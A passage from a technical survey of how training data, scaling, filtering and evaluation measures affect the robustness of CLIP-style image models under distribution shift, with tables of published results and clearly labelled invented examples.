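| Shutterstock | Stock images with captions | 15 million |
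| WIT | Wikipedia images with captions | 5 million |

On ImageNetV2, the models from all six sources follow a single line, so the choice of source makes almost no difference. It matters a great deal on the other three test sets. Shutterstock gives the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gives the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, Shutterstock, LAION and Conceptual Captions all do much better than the rest. Models trained on Wikipedia's images do not consistently outperform those trained on sources with little filtering, so careful curation does not guarantee robustness.

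These results make sense if each source helps with the kinds of picture it contains. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, and Reddit users post snapshots of objects at home that look somewhat like ObjectNet's images. This is a guess, because the experiment compared whole sources and not the kinds of image within them.

### Why a mixture is not as robust as its best source

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two data sources gave intermediate robustness, rather than matching the better source on every test. When they trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs doubled the data but gave the same intermediate line. Changing the proportions in small steps moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

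Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gave the same line as training on the mixture. Averaging also worked with a third source. A developer can therefore use little compute to estimate how a new source would change a model's robustness before starting a full training run.

To explain the intermediate line, Nguyen and colleagues use a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each image is a long list of numbers equal to yθ plus random noise, where the vector θ is the direction that separates the classes. The training data have one direction θ, and the two test sets have directions θ₁ and θ₂, because a teapot differs from a lighthouse in one way in photographs and in a slightly different way in sketches. A linear classifier learns roughly the direction of its training data, and its accuracy on test set i satisfies

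Φ⁻¹(accᵢ) ≈ K · ρᵢ · cos(θᵢ, θ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit, ρᵢ measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in that test set, and the cosine is 1 if the training and test directions agree. K depends on the amount of training data, their noise and the training algorithm, but it is the same for both test sets. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ [ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ)] / [ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ)] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

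More data of the same kind increases K and moves the classifier up its line. The slope of the line changes only if θ changes, which requires different data. In the proof by Miller and colleagues, the training data did not affect the slope, so their model could not describe a change in slope caused by different data.

As an invented example of mixing two data sources, suppose the classes differ only in the first two numbers of each image. They differ along the direction (1, 0) in test photographs and (0.6, 0.8) in test sketches, and both tests are equally noisy. For training data with direction (a, b), the slope is then 0.6 + 0.8 · b/a. Source A contains only photographs and has direction (1, 0), while Source B also contains some drawings and has direction (1, 0.25). A classifier trained on equal amounts of both learns the average direction, (1, 0.125).

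| Training data | Slope | Sketch accuracy at 84% on photographs | Sketch accuracy at 93% on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.6 | 73% | 82% |
| Half A, half B | 0.7 | 76% | 85% |
| Source B | 0.8 | 79% | 88% |

The mixture always scores 3 points lower on sketches than source B does at the same accuracy on photographs. But if the mixture has enough data to reach 93% on photographs, while source B alone has only enough to reach 84%, the mixture is also more accurate on sketches, at 85% against 79%. Diluting a good source therefore lowers effective robustness but can still raise relative robustness.

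A linear classifier can learn only one direction, whereas a deep network could in principle learn separate features for photographs and sketches. The linear model therefore shows why mixing sources might dilute robustness. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments, which used at most about 30 million image-text pairs. Those experiments also count against a simple version of the claim that CLIP is robust because its training data is diverse. Six sources are more diverse than one, but a model trained on a random sample from all six is no more robust on a given test than a model trained on the best single source for that test.

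### More data of the same kind

When a company trains a larger model on a larger dataset, it usually changes both the amount of data and the kind. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, kept the kind nearly constant. They trained CLIP models on 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion pairs from LAION, with five sizes of image encoder and up to 34 billion training examples, counting repeats. They then fitted a power law to the best models at each level of computing power C:

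error = β · C^α

A more negative exponent α means that errors fall faster as training compute increases. For comparison, they fitted the same law to three OpenAI models with the same architectures but trained on OpenAI's private dataset.

| Training data | α on ImageNet | α under shift | Fewer errors with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 22% on ImageNet, 26% under shift |
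| OpenAI's dataset | −0.16 | −0.24 | 31% on ImageNet, 42% under shift |

For models trained on LAION, the two exponents are similar, and accuracy under shift improves at about the same rate as accuracy on ImageNet, as expected of models moving along a single line. OpenAI's models improve faster on both tests, especially under shift.

Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference, since the training recipes were otherwise similar. The recipes differed mainly in batch size, which changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points in their control experiments. The models trained on LAION improved faster than OpenAI's at finding the image that matches a caption, which supports this explanation. If OpenAI had simply trained its models better, they should have had the advantage on that task too. However, three models are very few for fitting an exponent, and a difference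 between exponents does not itself measure effective robustness.

The study also shows that a larger dataset may not help if the model does not train long enough. With 3 or 13 billion training examples, counting repeats, the two smaller encoders did no better on 2.3 billion pairs than on 400 million, and sometimes did worse. With 34 billion examples, the larger dataset was clearly better. Returns from scale alone were modest. The best model reached 78.0% on ImageNet, and the power law predicted 79.1% for the next larger encoder with the same data and training length. A later study lists that encoder's actual result as 78.5%.

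### Different data from the same pool

That later study, *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), reversed the design. It fixed the model, the training code and the number of training examples, and varied only the data. It started with a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then applied several filters and trained a CLIP model on the pairs each filter kept.

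The best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on them reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model with the same architecture and training compute. Taking random subsets of the pool never helped, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept, not from having fewer of them.

It is less clear whether filtering also raises effective robustness. Gadre and colleagues report that their models are more robust than ImageNet-trained ones, but comparing the filters with each other requires a trend line for the pool itself, which the models trained on unfiltered data can supply. With a training budget of 1.28 billion examples, the unfiltered model scored 45.9% on ImageNet and averaged 37.8% on six shifted sets (the five used above plus ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A). With ten times the budget and a larger encoder, the scores were 72.3% and 61.2%. A straight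 line through these two points on the logit scale gives the predictions below for the smaller budget.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Under shift | Predicted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, caption length and image size | 298 million | 51.6% | 42.3% | 42.5% | −0.2 |
| LAION's rule | 130 million | 55.3% | 45.3% | 45.6% | −0.3 |
| Caption names an ImageNet class | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.5% | 46.2% | +0.3 |
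| Image resembles ImageNet's | 293 million | 57.2% | 45.4% | 47.2% | −1.8 |
| Image and text match, according to CLIP | 384 million | 57.8% | 47.4% | 47.7% | −0.3 |
| Both of the last two | 140 million | 63.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% | −1.6 |

Most filters move the model along the pool's own line, but the two that select images by their resemblance to ImageNet's training images put the model almost 2 points below that line. Selecting by class names in the captions doesn't have this effect. An image can show a teapot without looking like an ImageNet photograph of a teapot, and a filter that removes such images makes the training data more like ImageNet and less like the shifted sets.

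This also bears on a theoretical model by Nguyen and colleagues, in which filtering noisy data with a more robust model makes the filtered data more robust than the original. They suggested this as one reason LAION, which was filtered with CLIP, works so well. But in the table above, filtering with CLIP raises ImageNet accuracy by about 12 points and leaves effective robustness unchanged relative to the raw pool. At the larger budget, the CLIP-filtered model scored 65.5% under shift, and the line predicts 65.4%. Either CLIP is no more robust on these tests than a model trained on the raw pool, or the effect is too small to see in an average over six test sets. The line is based on only two models, so it could also hide a small gain.

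Gadre and colleagues also added pairs from Conceptual Captions, YFCC, RedCaps and Shutterstock to CLIP-filtered data, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points at the smaller budget. This is consistent with the finding that mixing dilutes robustness, because a model trained on mixed data can be more accurate overall but still less robust, at equal ImageNet accuracy, than one trained on the best single source.

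### The scores of newer models

By 2025, developers were training CLIP's successors on billions of pairs. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's models on a dataset of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. They replaced CLIP's contrastive loss with one that classifies every combination of image and text in the batch separately by whether they match, and added tasks such as captioning and predicting hidden parts of an image. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to CLIP in Meta's *Perception Encoder*, training the model on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions.

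The table compares the largest version of each with the best CLIP model of 2021 and a small model from the first SigLIP series. Bolya and colleagues report the scores of the three newer models.

| | CLIP | Small SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the image encoder | 0.3 billion | 0.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
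| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 69.5% | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 67.9% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| ObjectNet (ImageNet's class names) | 70.0% | 70.7% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 90.2% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.1% | 45.1% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3% | 68.7% | 86.5% | 86.8% |

Much of the progress since 2021 came early. Google's BASIC, trained on private data, already averaged 84.1% on these five sets in 2021. Perception Encoder later scored slightly higher with public data. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are now close to solved.

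Neither team reports effective robustness for these results. Tschannen and colleagues list accuracies, and Bolya and colleagues give a "robustness" score of 86.6. That score is the plain average of six accuracies, including accuracy on ImageNet, so it could rise without any gain in effective robustness.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, calculated from the trend line of Andreassen and colleagues, is 5.9 points for CLIP, 4.6 for SigLIP 2 and 4.4 for Perception Encoder. The newer models have a smaller gap to close because the predicted drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 shrinks at high accuracy. The three models recover 49%, 47% and 46% of that drop, respectively. The trend line is less certain at 85% ImageNet accuracy, which few models trained only on ImageNet reach. Still, on this test, the closest to ImageNet, four years of larger models and datasets seem to have moved CLIP's successors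 up the line that CLIP was already on. This agrees with the finding that all six web sources share one line on ImageNetV2.

CLIP and the small SigLIP model have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP scores 7.7 points higher on sketches and 32 points lower on ImageNet-A. Training data may explain the difference on sketches. The difference on ImageNet-A is harder to attribute to a single cause, because this CLIP model also has a larger encoder and takes higher-resolution images as input.

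A fairer comparison is between the small SigLIP model and DFN, which have the same encoder size, image resolution and ImageNet accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues list ObjectNet accuracies of 70.7% for SigLIP and 63.2% for DFN. They note that DFN's builders filtered its training data with a network they had fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other datasets. The two models also differ in data source and loss, but given the DataComp results, a low ObjectNet score would be expected from a filter that favours images like ImageNet's.

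The gains at a fixed encoder size also vary by dataset. *The Geometry of Robustness* gives baseline scores for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size scores 9.8 points higher than that baseline on ImageNet, 20.6 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 14.1 higher on ImageNet-R, but only 4.9 higher on ImageNet-A.

### Changes to the training recipe

Bolya and colleagues also provide evidence that the training recipe matters as well as the data. They kept compute and a dataset of 2.3 billion pairs fixed, and changed the recipe one step at a time. Nearly every change improved their six-test average more than their ImageNet score.

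| Change | ImageNet | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| A different optimiser and higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Higher image resolution at the end of training | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| A new way to encode positions in the image | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| A new way to combine features into one vector | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Together these changes raise accuracy by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by 5.0 points on average across ImageNet and the five shifted sets. The average gain on the shifted sets alone is about 5.6 points. Bolya and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training can improve robustness.

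That conclusion may go too far, because accuracy on ImageNet-A climbs very steeply with accuracy on ImageNet, even among models with similar training. From the base to the large version of SigLIP 2, ImageNet accuracy rises by 4.9 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 29.3. So a change that simply made the model better could raise the average more than it raises ImageNet accuracy. Without a trend line for each test set, we can't conclude from these figures that the recipe changed effective robustness.

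Some of their results are harder to explain in this way. Heavier cropping, changes in brightness and mirror images raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Heavy cropping often leaves only part of an object in view, which may help with ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints. Training the largest model on videos raised accuracy by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-A, but by only 0.2 on ImageNet and not at all on ImageNetV2. The videos were few compared with the billions of images, but their frames differ in kind from those images and had more detailed captions, so this gain fits the explanation based on data.

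### Image-only training at web scale

The 2022 experiments suggested that captions are hardly necessary for robustness, but they used small models. Developers have since trained image-only models larger than most of CLIP's successors. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image encoder with 7 billion weights, trained without text. Like earlier versions of DINO, it learns by matching its features for part of an image to those that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from a larger view.

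A linear classifier on DINOv3's features reaches about 88% on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the linear probe on OpenAI's best CLIP model, which has a much smaller encoder. Large-scale training without captions can therefore produce features that separate ImageNet's classes. DINOv3 measures accuracy under shift by applying the classifier trained on ImageNet to ObjectNet. The result is not comparable with CLIP's zero-shot score, because fitting a classifier to ImageNet can itself reduce robustness, as it did for CLIP. A fair test would fit the same kind of classifier to both encoders, or pair both with a text encoder.

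For one version of its model, *DINOv3* freezes the image encoder, adds two trainable layers on top, and trains a new text encoder to match images with their captions. This version can classify images from class names, as CLIP does, even though most of its image encoder was trained without captions. That makes it the right version to compare with CLIP's zero-shot models.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compares the two kinds of training on answering questions about images. Its CLIP-type models averaged 52.3% with 1 billion weights and 53.0% with 7 billion, so enlarging the encoder alone barely helped. But this task depends on reading text and charts as well as recognising objects, so the results are weak evidence about classification under shift.

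Stronger evidence comes from LiT-22B, a Google model built much like the text version of DINOv3. Google trained its image encoder, which has about 22 billion weights, on labelled images and added a text encoder afterwards. Bolya and colleagues list its zero-shot scores as 85.9% on ImageNet, 80.9% on ImageNetV2, 87.6% on ObjectNet, 90.1% on ImageNet-A and 96.0% on ImageNet-R. These are all within 2.5 points of Perception Encoder's scores. LiT-22B's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 4.5 points, about the same as for the two models trained on captions from the start.

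An image encoder can therefore reach this level of robustness without learning from captions, at least if it is very large. But LiT-22B's encoder learned from Google's private set of labeled images, JFT, whose labels overlap heavily with ImageNet's, and this weakens the comparison. Cherti and colleagues note that researchers had found a matching JFT class for 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The result also doesn't show that an encoder trained on images without labels or captions would do as well.

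## Measuring the gain against two familiar test sets

Every effective robustness figure so far uses accuracy on ImageNet to predict accuracy on shifted images. This is a fair starting point for a network trained on ImageNet, but for a model trained on web images, ImageNet is already a distribution shift. Such a model scores lower on ImageNet than on images like its training data, so the trend line predicts lower accuracy on the shifted images too. The model can then beat the prediction without handling shift any better. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch may explain the surprising robustness of models like CLIP.

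### Opposite rankings of the same models

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr images that Fang and colleagues had used. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, each group had its own line, and the YFCC line was higher except at extremely low accuracies, which agreed with the earlier work. They then replaced ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis with accuracy on a test set of YFCC images. The ImageNetV2 scores did not change, but the line for the ImageNet models was now mostly higher. A researcher who used Flickr photographs as the standard would have concluded that training on ImageNet makes models robust.

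Four invented models show how this can happen.

| Model | ImageNet | Web images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of ImageNet | 70% | 60% | 56% |
| Trained on part of ImageNet | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| Trained on many web images | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| Trained on few web images | 49% | 60% | 45% |

Each kind of model looks robust when the reference test resembles the other kind's training data. Of two models with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, the web-trained one is 11 points more accurate on the shifted images. The ImageNet-trained model has the same 11-point lead on the shifted images when the two models compared both have 60% accuracy on web images instead.

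YFCC and LAION images have text but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labeled them by searching for ImageNet class names in the tags of YFCC images and the full captions of LAION images. They kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class. From each class with at least 100 such images, they held 50 out of the training data for testing. The resulting test sets have 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. Each comparison uses only the classes that all its test sets share.

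Some of these labels must be wrong, as some were in the similar text search by Fang and colleagues. Web-trained models may lose less accuracy to such errors because they learned from text that describes images in the same way. If so, ImageNet models score too low on the web test sets and look too robust when those sets are the reference. Shi and colleagues accept that human labelling could improve the test sets but found the automatic labels good enough for their purpose.

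### A plane in place of a line

Their solution is to predict accuracy on the shifted images from both familiar test sets at once. For a model with accuracy x on ImageNet and y on the web test set, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b come from an ordinary least-squares fit. On logit axes this is a plane, where the older method had a line. Effective robustness is again actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy:

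ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(x, y)

In the invented example, a plane with w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.4 predicts the shifted accuracy of all four models, so none of them has any effective robustness by this measure.

To fit the real planes, Shi and colleagues trained ResNets on ImageNet, on YFCC-15M and on 15 million random pairs from LAION-400M. They also trained on subsets containing 5% to 50% of each dataset, and on mixtures of ImageNet with one of the web sources. Together with some vision transformers trained on ImageNet, these made 103 models for the YFCC comparison and 107 for LAION. The mixtures add combinations of x and y that neither source produces alone.

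Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to all of these models, including the web-trained ones, and did the same for the single line they used for comparison. Taori and colleagues had fitted their line only to standard ImageNet models. Zero on Shi and colleagues' scale is therefore an average over all the training sources, and ImageNet models can fall well below it, so the distance between the groups is more informative than either group's distance from zero.

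| Shifted set | ImageNet models, line | LAION models, line | ImageNet models, plane | LAION models, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.21 | +1.42 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | +9.48 | −0.54 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | +8.71 | −0.72 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | +4.24 | +1.14 | +1.77 |
| Average | −5.05 | +5.96 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

With ImageNet as the only reference, the LAION models average 11.0 points more effective robustness than the ImageNet models, but the difference shrinks to 0.02 points with both references. Adding the second reference also lowers the YFCC models' average from 2.59 points to 0.77, and their gap from the ImageNet models from 4.2 points to 0.7. A comparison of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet gave a similar result. On three reproductions or variants of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet networks averaged 2.58 points of effective robustness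 with CIFAR-10 as the only reference and 0.04 with both.

The plane also predicts individual models better than the line does. The table gives R² for both.

| Shifted set | YFCC, line | YFCC, plane | LAION, line | LAION, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

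ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts ImageNet-R accuracy across a mixed group of ImageNet and LAION models. The line fitted to ImageNet accuracy alone has an average error of 9.23 points, which the plane cuts to 1.32. An extra variable never makes a least-squares fit worse, so a higher R² alone is weak evidence for the plane, but the plane also works for models outside the fit. When Shi and colleagues fitted it without any of the models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, it still predicted those models' ImageNet-R accuracy with an average error of 1.56 points. Including them reduced this error only to 1.19.

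### An exception among larger models

The plane fits some models trained by other groups less well. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, includes vision transformers trained on all of LAION-400M. With ImageNet as the only reference, these models have an effective robustness of 39.80 points on ImageNet-R. With both references, this falls to 7.49, and the values on the other three test sets are close to zero (+0.38 on ImageNetV2, −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch and −1.35 on ObjectNet). The average across all four is 1.30, which is small partly because gains and losses cancel.

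The plane accounts for about four fifths of the OpenCLIP models' apparent gain on renditions, but the remaining 7.49 points exceed the gain that most changes to ImageNet training have produced on a natural shift. This remainder may be real, or it may come from extrapolating the plane too far, since the LAION models used in the fit were ResNets trained on at most 15 million pairs. The same OpenCLIP models fall slightly below the prediction on ImageNet-Sketch, so there is little support for a general gain on stylised images.

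SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with SimCLR on the same YFCC images, keeps 3.19 points on average and 5.02 on ObjectNet. The training method may therefore matter after all. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because SimCLR also trains on altered copies of the images, which arguably changes the training data.

Fine-tuned models give the strangest results. The LAION models average 0.00 on the two-reference measure before fine-tuning. A group of LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet averages +2.01, and WiSE-FT weight averaging raises this to +4.68. On ImageNet-Sketch, plain fine-tuning leaves the models 7.50 points above the plane. With ImageNet as the only reference, the fine-tuned models average −1.29, consistent with the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes effective robustness. Fine-tuning probably lowers accuracy on LAION images, which lowers the plane's prediction and makes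 the model look robust. The two-reference measure can thus reward a model for getting worse on one of the references, much as the single-reference measure can reward random guessing.

### Whether the measure removes the effect of the data

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. They contrast this with the claim by Fang and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues that training data determine CLIP's robustness, but the two conclusions are compatible.

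Suppose that training on varied web images teaches a model to recognise many kinds of picture, which raises its accuracy on both held-out web images and drawings. Comparing models with equal accuracy on web images then leaves out part of the benefit of the training data. A study of exercise and heart disease would make the same mistake if it compared only people with equal blood pressure, because exercise helps partly by lowering blood pressure.

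The invented models above support both conclusions. At 60% accuracy on ImageNet, training on web images instead of ImageNet raises accuracy on the shifted images from 45% to 56%. This gain from different data is large, and it matters to anyone choosing a model for the shifted images. But all four models lie on the plane, so they have no effective robustness by the two-reference measure.

The plane does test whether CLIP has an advantage beyond what its accuracy on familiar images predicts. Captions or the contrastive loss might have given it one. The ImageNet models in the YFCC comparison include ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained on class names in a template, while the web models learned from real captions. One plane predicts the ImageNetV2 accuracy of all of them to within about half a point. That leaves very little for captions or the loss to add on this test, as Fang and colleagues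 also found.

The large improvements on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch call for more caution, because the method assumes that the two familiar test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted set. Shi and colleagues reason that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION consist of ordinary online images and are all far from sketches. But if LAION's test images include drawings, the plane predicts accuracy on renditions partly from accuracy on drawings. This would explain why adding the LAION test helps so much more on renditions than on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted sets may be less new to web-trained models than to ImageNet models. They also left out ImageNet-A, which behaves differently because its images were chosen from those that one network misclassified.

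More fundamentally, the measure requires a test set for each model's training source. The original CLIP, which started the debate in 2021, was trained on private data, so nobody outside OpenAI can make that test set, and the study does not test the model directly. Models with three or four training sources would need three or four test sets, and many more trained models to fit the baseline. Shi and colleagues do not offer their measure as a replacement for the old one when all the models are trained on the same dataset. The two measures sometimes disagree on such models, and they tend to rank LAION models in opposite order on ImageNetV2.

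The choice of measure depends on the question. The ImageNet line, together with information about the training data, is appropriate for estimating a model's accuracy on sketches from its ImageNet accuracy. The plane shows whether CLIP does better on unfamiliar images than its accuracy on familiar ones suggests, and most of the models in this study do not.

### Shifts where the line breaks or slopes down

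Both measures assume that models with similar training data follow a line. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where better accuracy on familiar images goes with worse accuracy on shifted ones. Their main example was Camelyon17, a dataset that tests whether a network can detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. They took ten networks trained from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data.

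Within almost every network, the versions that did better on slides from the familiar hospitals did worse on slides from the new one. The differences on the familiar slides were small, and some were visible only in enlarged plots. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. This made the downward trend obvious. Some plots rose and then fell, as if the classifiers first learned useful features and then learned features specific to the training hospitals.

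Earlier studies could easily have missed these downward trends. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the trends disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on the familiar slides and very different accuracy on the new ones. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same shape and no trade-offs. Testing many architectures does not solve the problem, because different architectures often learn similar things. Teney and colleagues also tested five more datasets and found downward trends, to varying degrees, in four.

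A small invented case shows where a downward line comes from. Suppose a classifier can identify an animal by its shape, which gives the right answer for 80% of images anywhere, or by the background, which is right for 90% of the familiar images and 10% of the shifted ones. If it goes by the background for a share q of the images, its accuracies are

acc₁ = 80% + 10q and acc₂ = 80% − 70q

with q between 0 and 1 and the changes in percentage points. Each point gained on the familiar images costs seven on the shifted ones. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. If a spurious feature's relation to the answer changes enough, adding it to the model reduces the error on familiar data and increases it on shifted data.

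They expect trade-offs to appear as distribution shifts grow larger. They place the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 at the mild end of the range, where accuracy on one test predicts accuracy on the other. They do not expect more training data to remove the trade-offs unless the data is also selected in some way, because a larger sample from the same source has the same biases.

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found other breaks in the trend by testing pruned CIFAR-10 networks, from which they had removed 50% to 95% of the weights. On artificially brightened images the usual linear trend held, with an average R² between 0.89 and 0.97 depending on the pruning method. On images with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel at random, R² was only 0.10 to 0.47, and for one pruning method the average slope was −1.16. Both shifts are synthetic. On CIFAR-10.1,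 a natural shift, the slopes stayed positive, so the result casts doubt on the trend under noise and similar distortions more than on the ImageNet trend line.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also looked for a property that would predict accuracy under shift better than in-distribution accuracy does. They split images into frequency components (low frequencies carry broad patches of light and dark, high ones fine detail) and measured how a network's outputs changed as they altered these components. For averaged CLIP models, such measures predicted robustness much better than ImageNet accuracy did, but no measure was best across all models and shifts.

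### What a clean line can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a tight upward line can be a sign of a weak test, even though it suggests that improving ordinary accuracy also helps on new images. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features and show that the upward line disappears when these conditions hold. Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a forerunner of that study, describes one such condition in words. The spurious feature has to point the other way in the shifted data, or become a much weaker guide to the answer.

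If the background in the invented case above were right for 85% of the shifted images instead of 10%, accuracy on the shifted set would be 80% + 5q. The line would slope upward, and the best classifier on both tests would be the one that ignores the animal. The shifted test can expose this classifier only if the background is right for fewer than 80% of the shifted images, which makes it a worse guide than shape.

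Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network can learn to detect the tube. It will then do well at a second hospital if patients there also have tubes, but it will fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

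Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used collections of shifted datasets they checked showed the upward line, and they recommend giving priority to datasets that don't. Stanford HAI names the collections as DomainBed and WILDS, so the finding does not directly cover the ImageNet variants used to test CLIP, but the same reasoning applies. The line from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is among the cleanest on record, and the two sets were built to be alike, so a shortcut that works on one probably works on the other. CLIP's position above that line is therefore weak evidence about whether it uses such shortcuts. A test set without the line isn't necessarily a good test either, since Sanyal and colleagues had shown that noisy data can also turn the correlation negative.

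Average accuracy may also hide failures within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, searched for a group of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They used separate sets of models to choose the images and to test the result.

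| Shifted data | Images | Largest group with a clear negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Object photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Sketches, after training on photos, paintings and cartoons (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

Across all the X-rays, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy is 0.86, but on the selected 55,000 it is −0.60. Random groups of the same size keep the positive correlation, and the images that models most often get wrong have a correlation near zero. These controls make it unlikely that the program is just picking hard images, but they don't fully exclude it. A wrong label can also have the same effect as a spurious feature. In a task with two answers, a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often, so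 its measured accuracy on that image will fall. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint that the overall upward trend is "often" a product of mixing different images, but in the conference abstract they say only that it "can be".

Some researchers would say that a cue is not spurious if it helps on average across new images. That position is reasonable for a user who cares only about the average, but poor for a hospital if the errors fall on a particular group of patients. The selected X-rays did contain a higher share of some lung conditions than the full set. The sketch test is the closest of these tests to ImageNet-Sketch, and its affected group is only about 6% of the images.

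Salaudeen and colleagues also tested zero-shot vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, on the selected images. The correlations were no longer negative, and ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on tissue slides. They warn against reading this as robustness. These models had not trained specifically on the familiar images or the shifted ones, so they may have seen neither set before, or both on the web. OODSelect had found images that mislead models trained on one dataset, and a model trained on other data may rely on different shortcuts.

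## Removing training images that resemble the test images

CLIP learned from images on the web, and many of the shifted test images came from the web too. Its training data may therefore have included some of the test images and close matches to others. If so, a high score on these tests would be weak evidence that CLIP handles unfamiliar images well. In 2021, OpenAI checked for copies of the test images in the training data. In 2023, another group trained CLIP without the web images that most resembled the test images.

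### OpenAI's search for copies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues left copies of test images in CLIP's training data and estimated how much the copies raised its scores. To delete every copy before training, OpenAI would have had to know in advance every test that anyone might run, and each new test would have meant training CLIP again.

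The CLIP team first looked for copies by comparing the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces, but this worked poorly. Pictures of two different soccer balls, or of two flowers of the same species, could have almost perfect similarity. Two copies of the same picture could have surprisingly low similarity if it showed fur or stripes and the copies had been resized by different methods. The team therefore trained a separate network to find copies, using about 30 million images. It learned to match each image with a version altered by random cropping, resizing, slight rotation, compression and colour changes. By the end of training, it did this almost perfectly.

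For each of 35 test sets, the team inspected the closest matches by eye and chose a threshold that kept out false ones. This divided the test set into images with a copy in the training data and "clean" images without one. If copied images make up a share c of the test set, they raise overall accuracy by

acc_all − acc_clean = c · (acc_copied − acc_clean)

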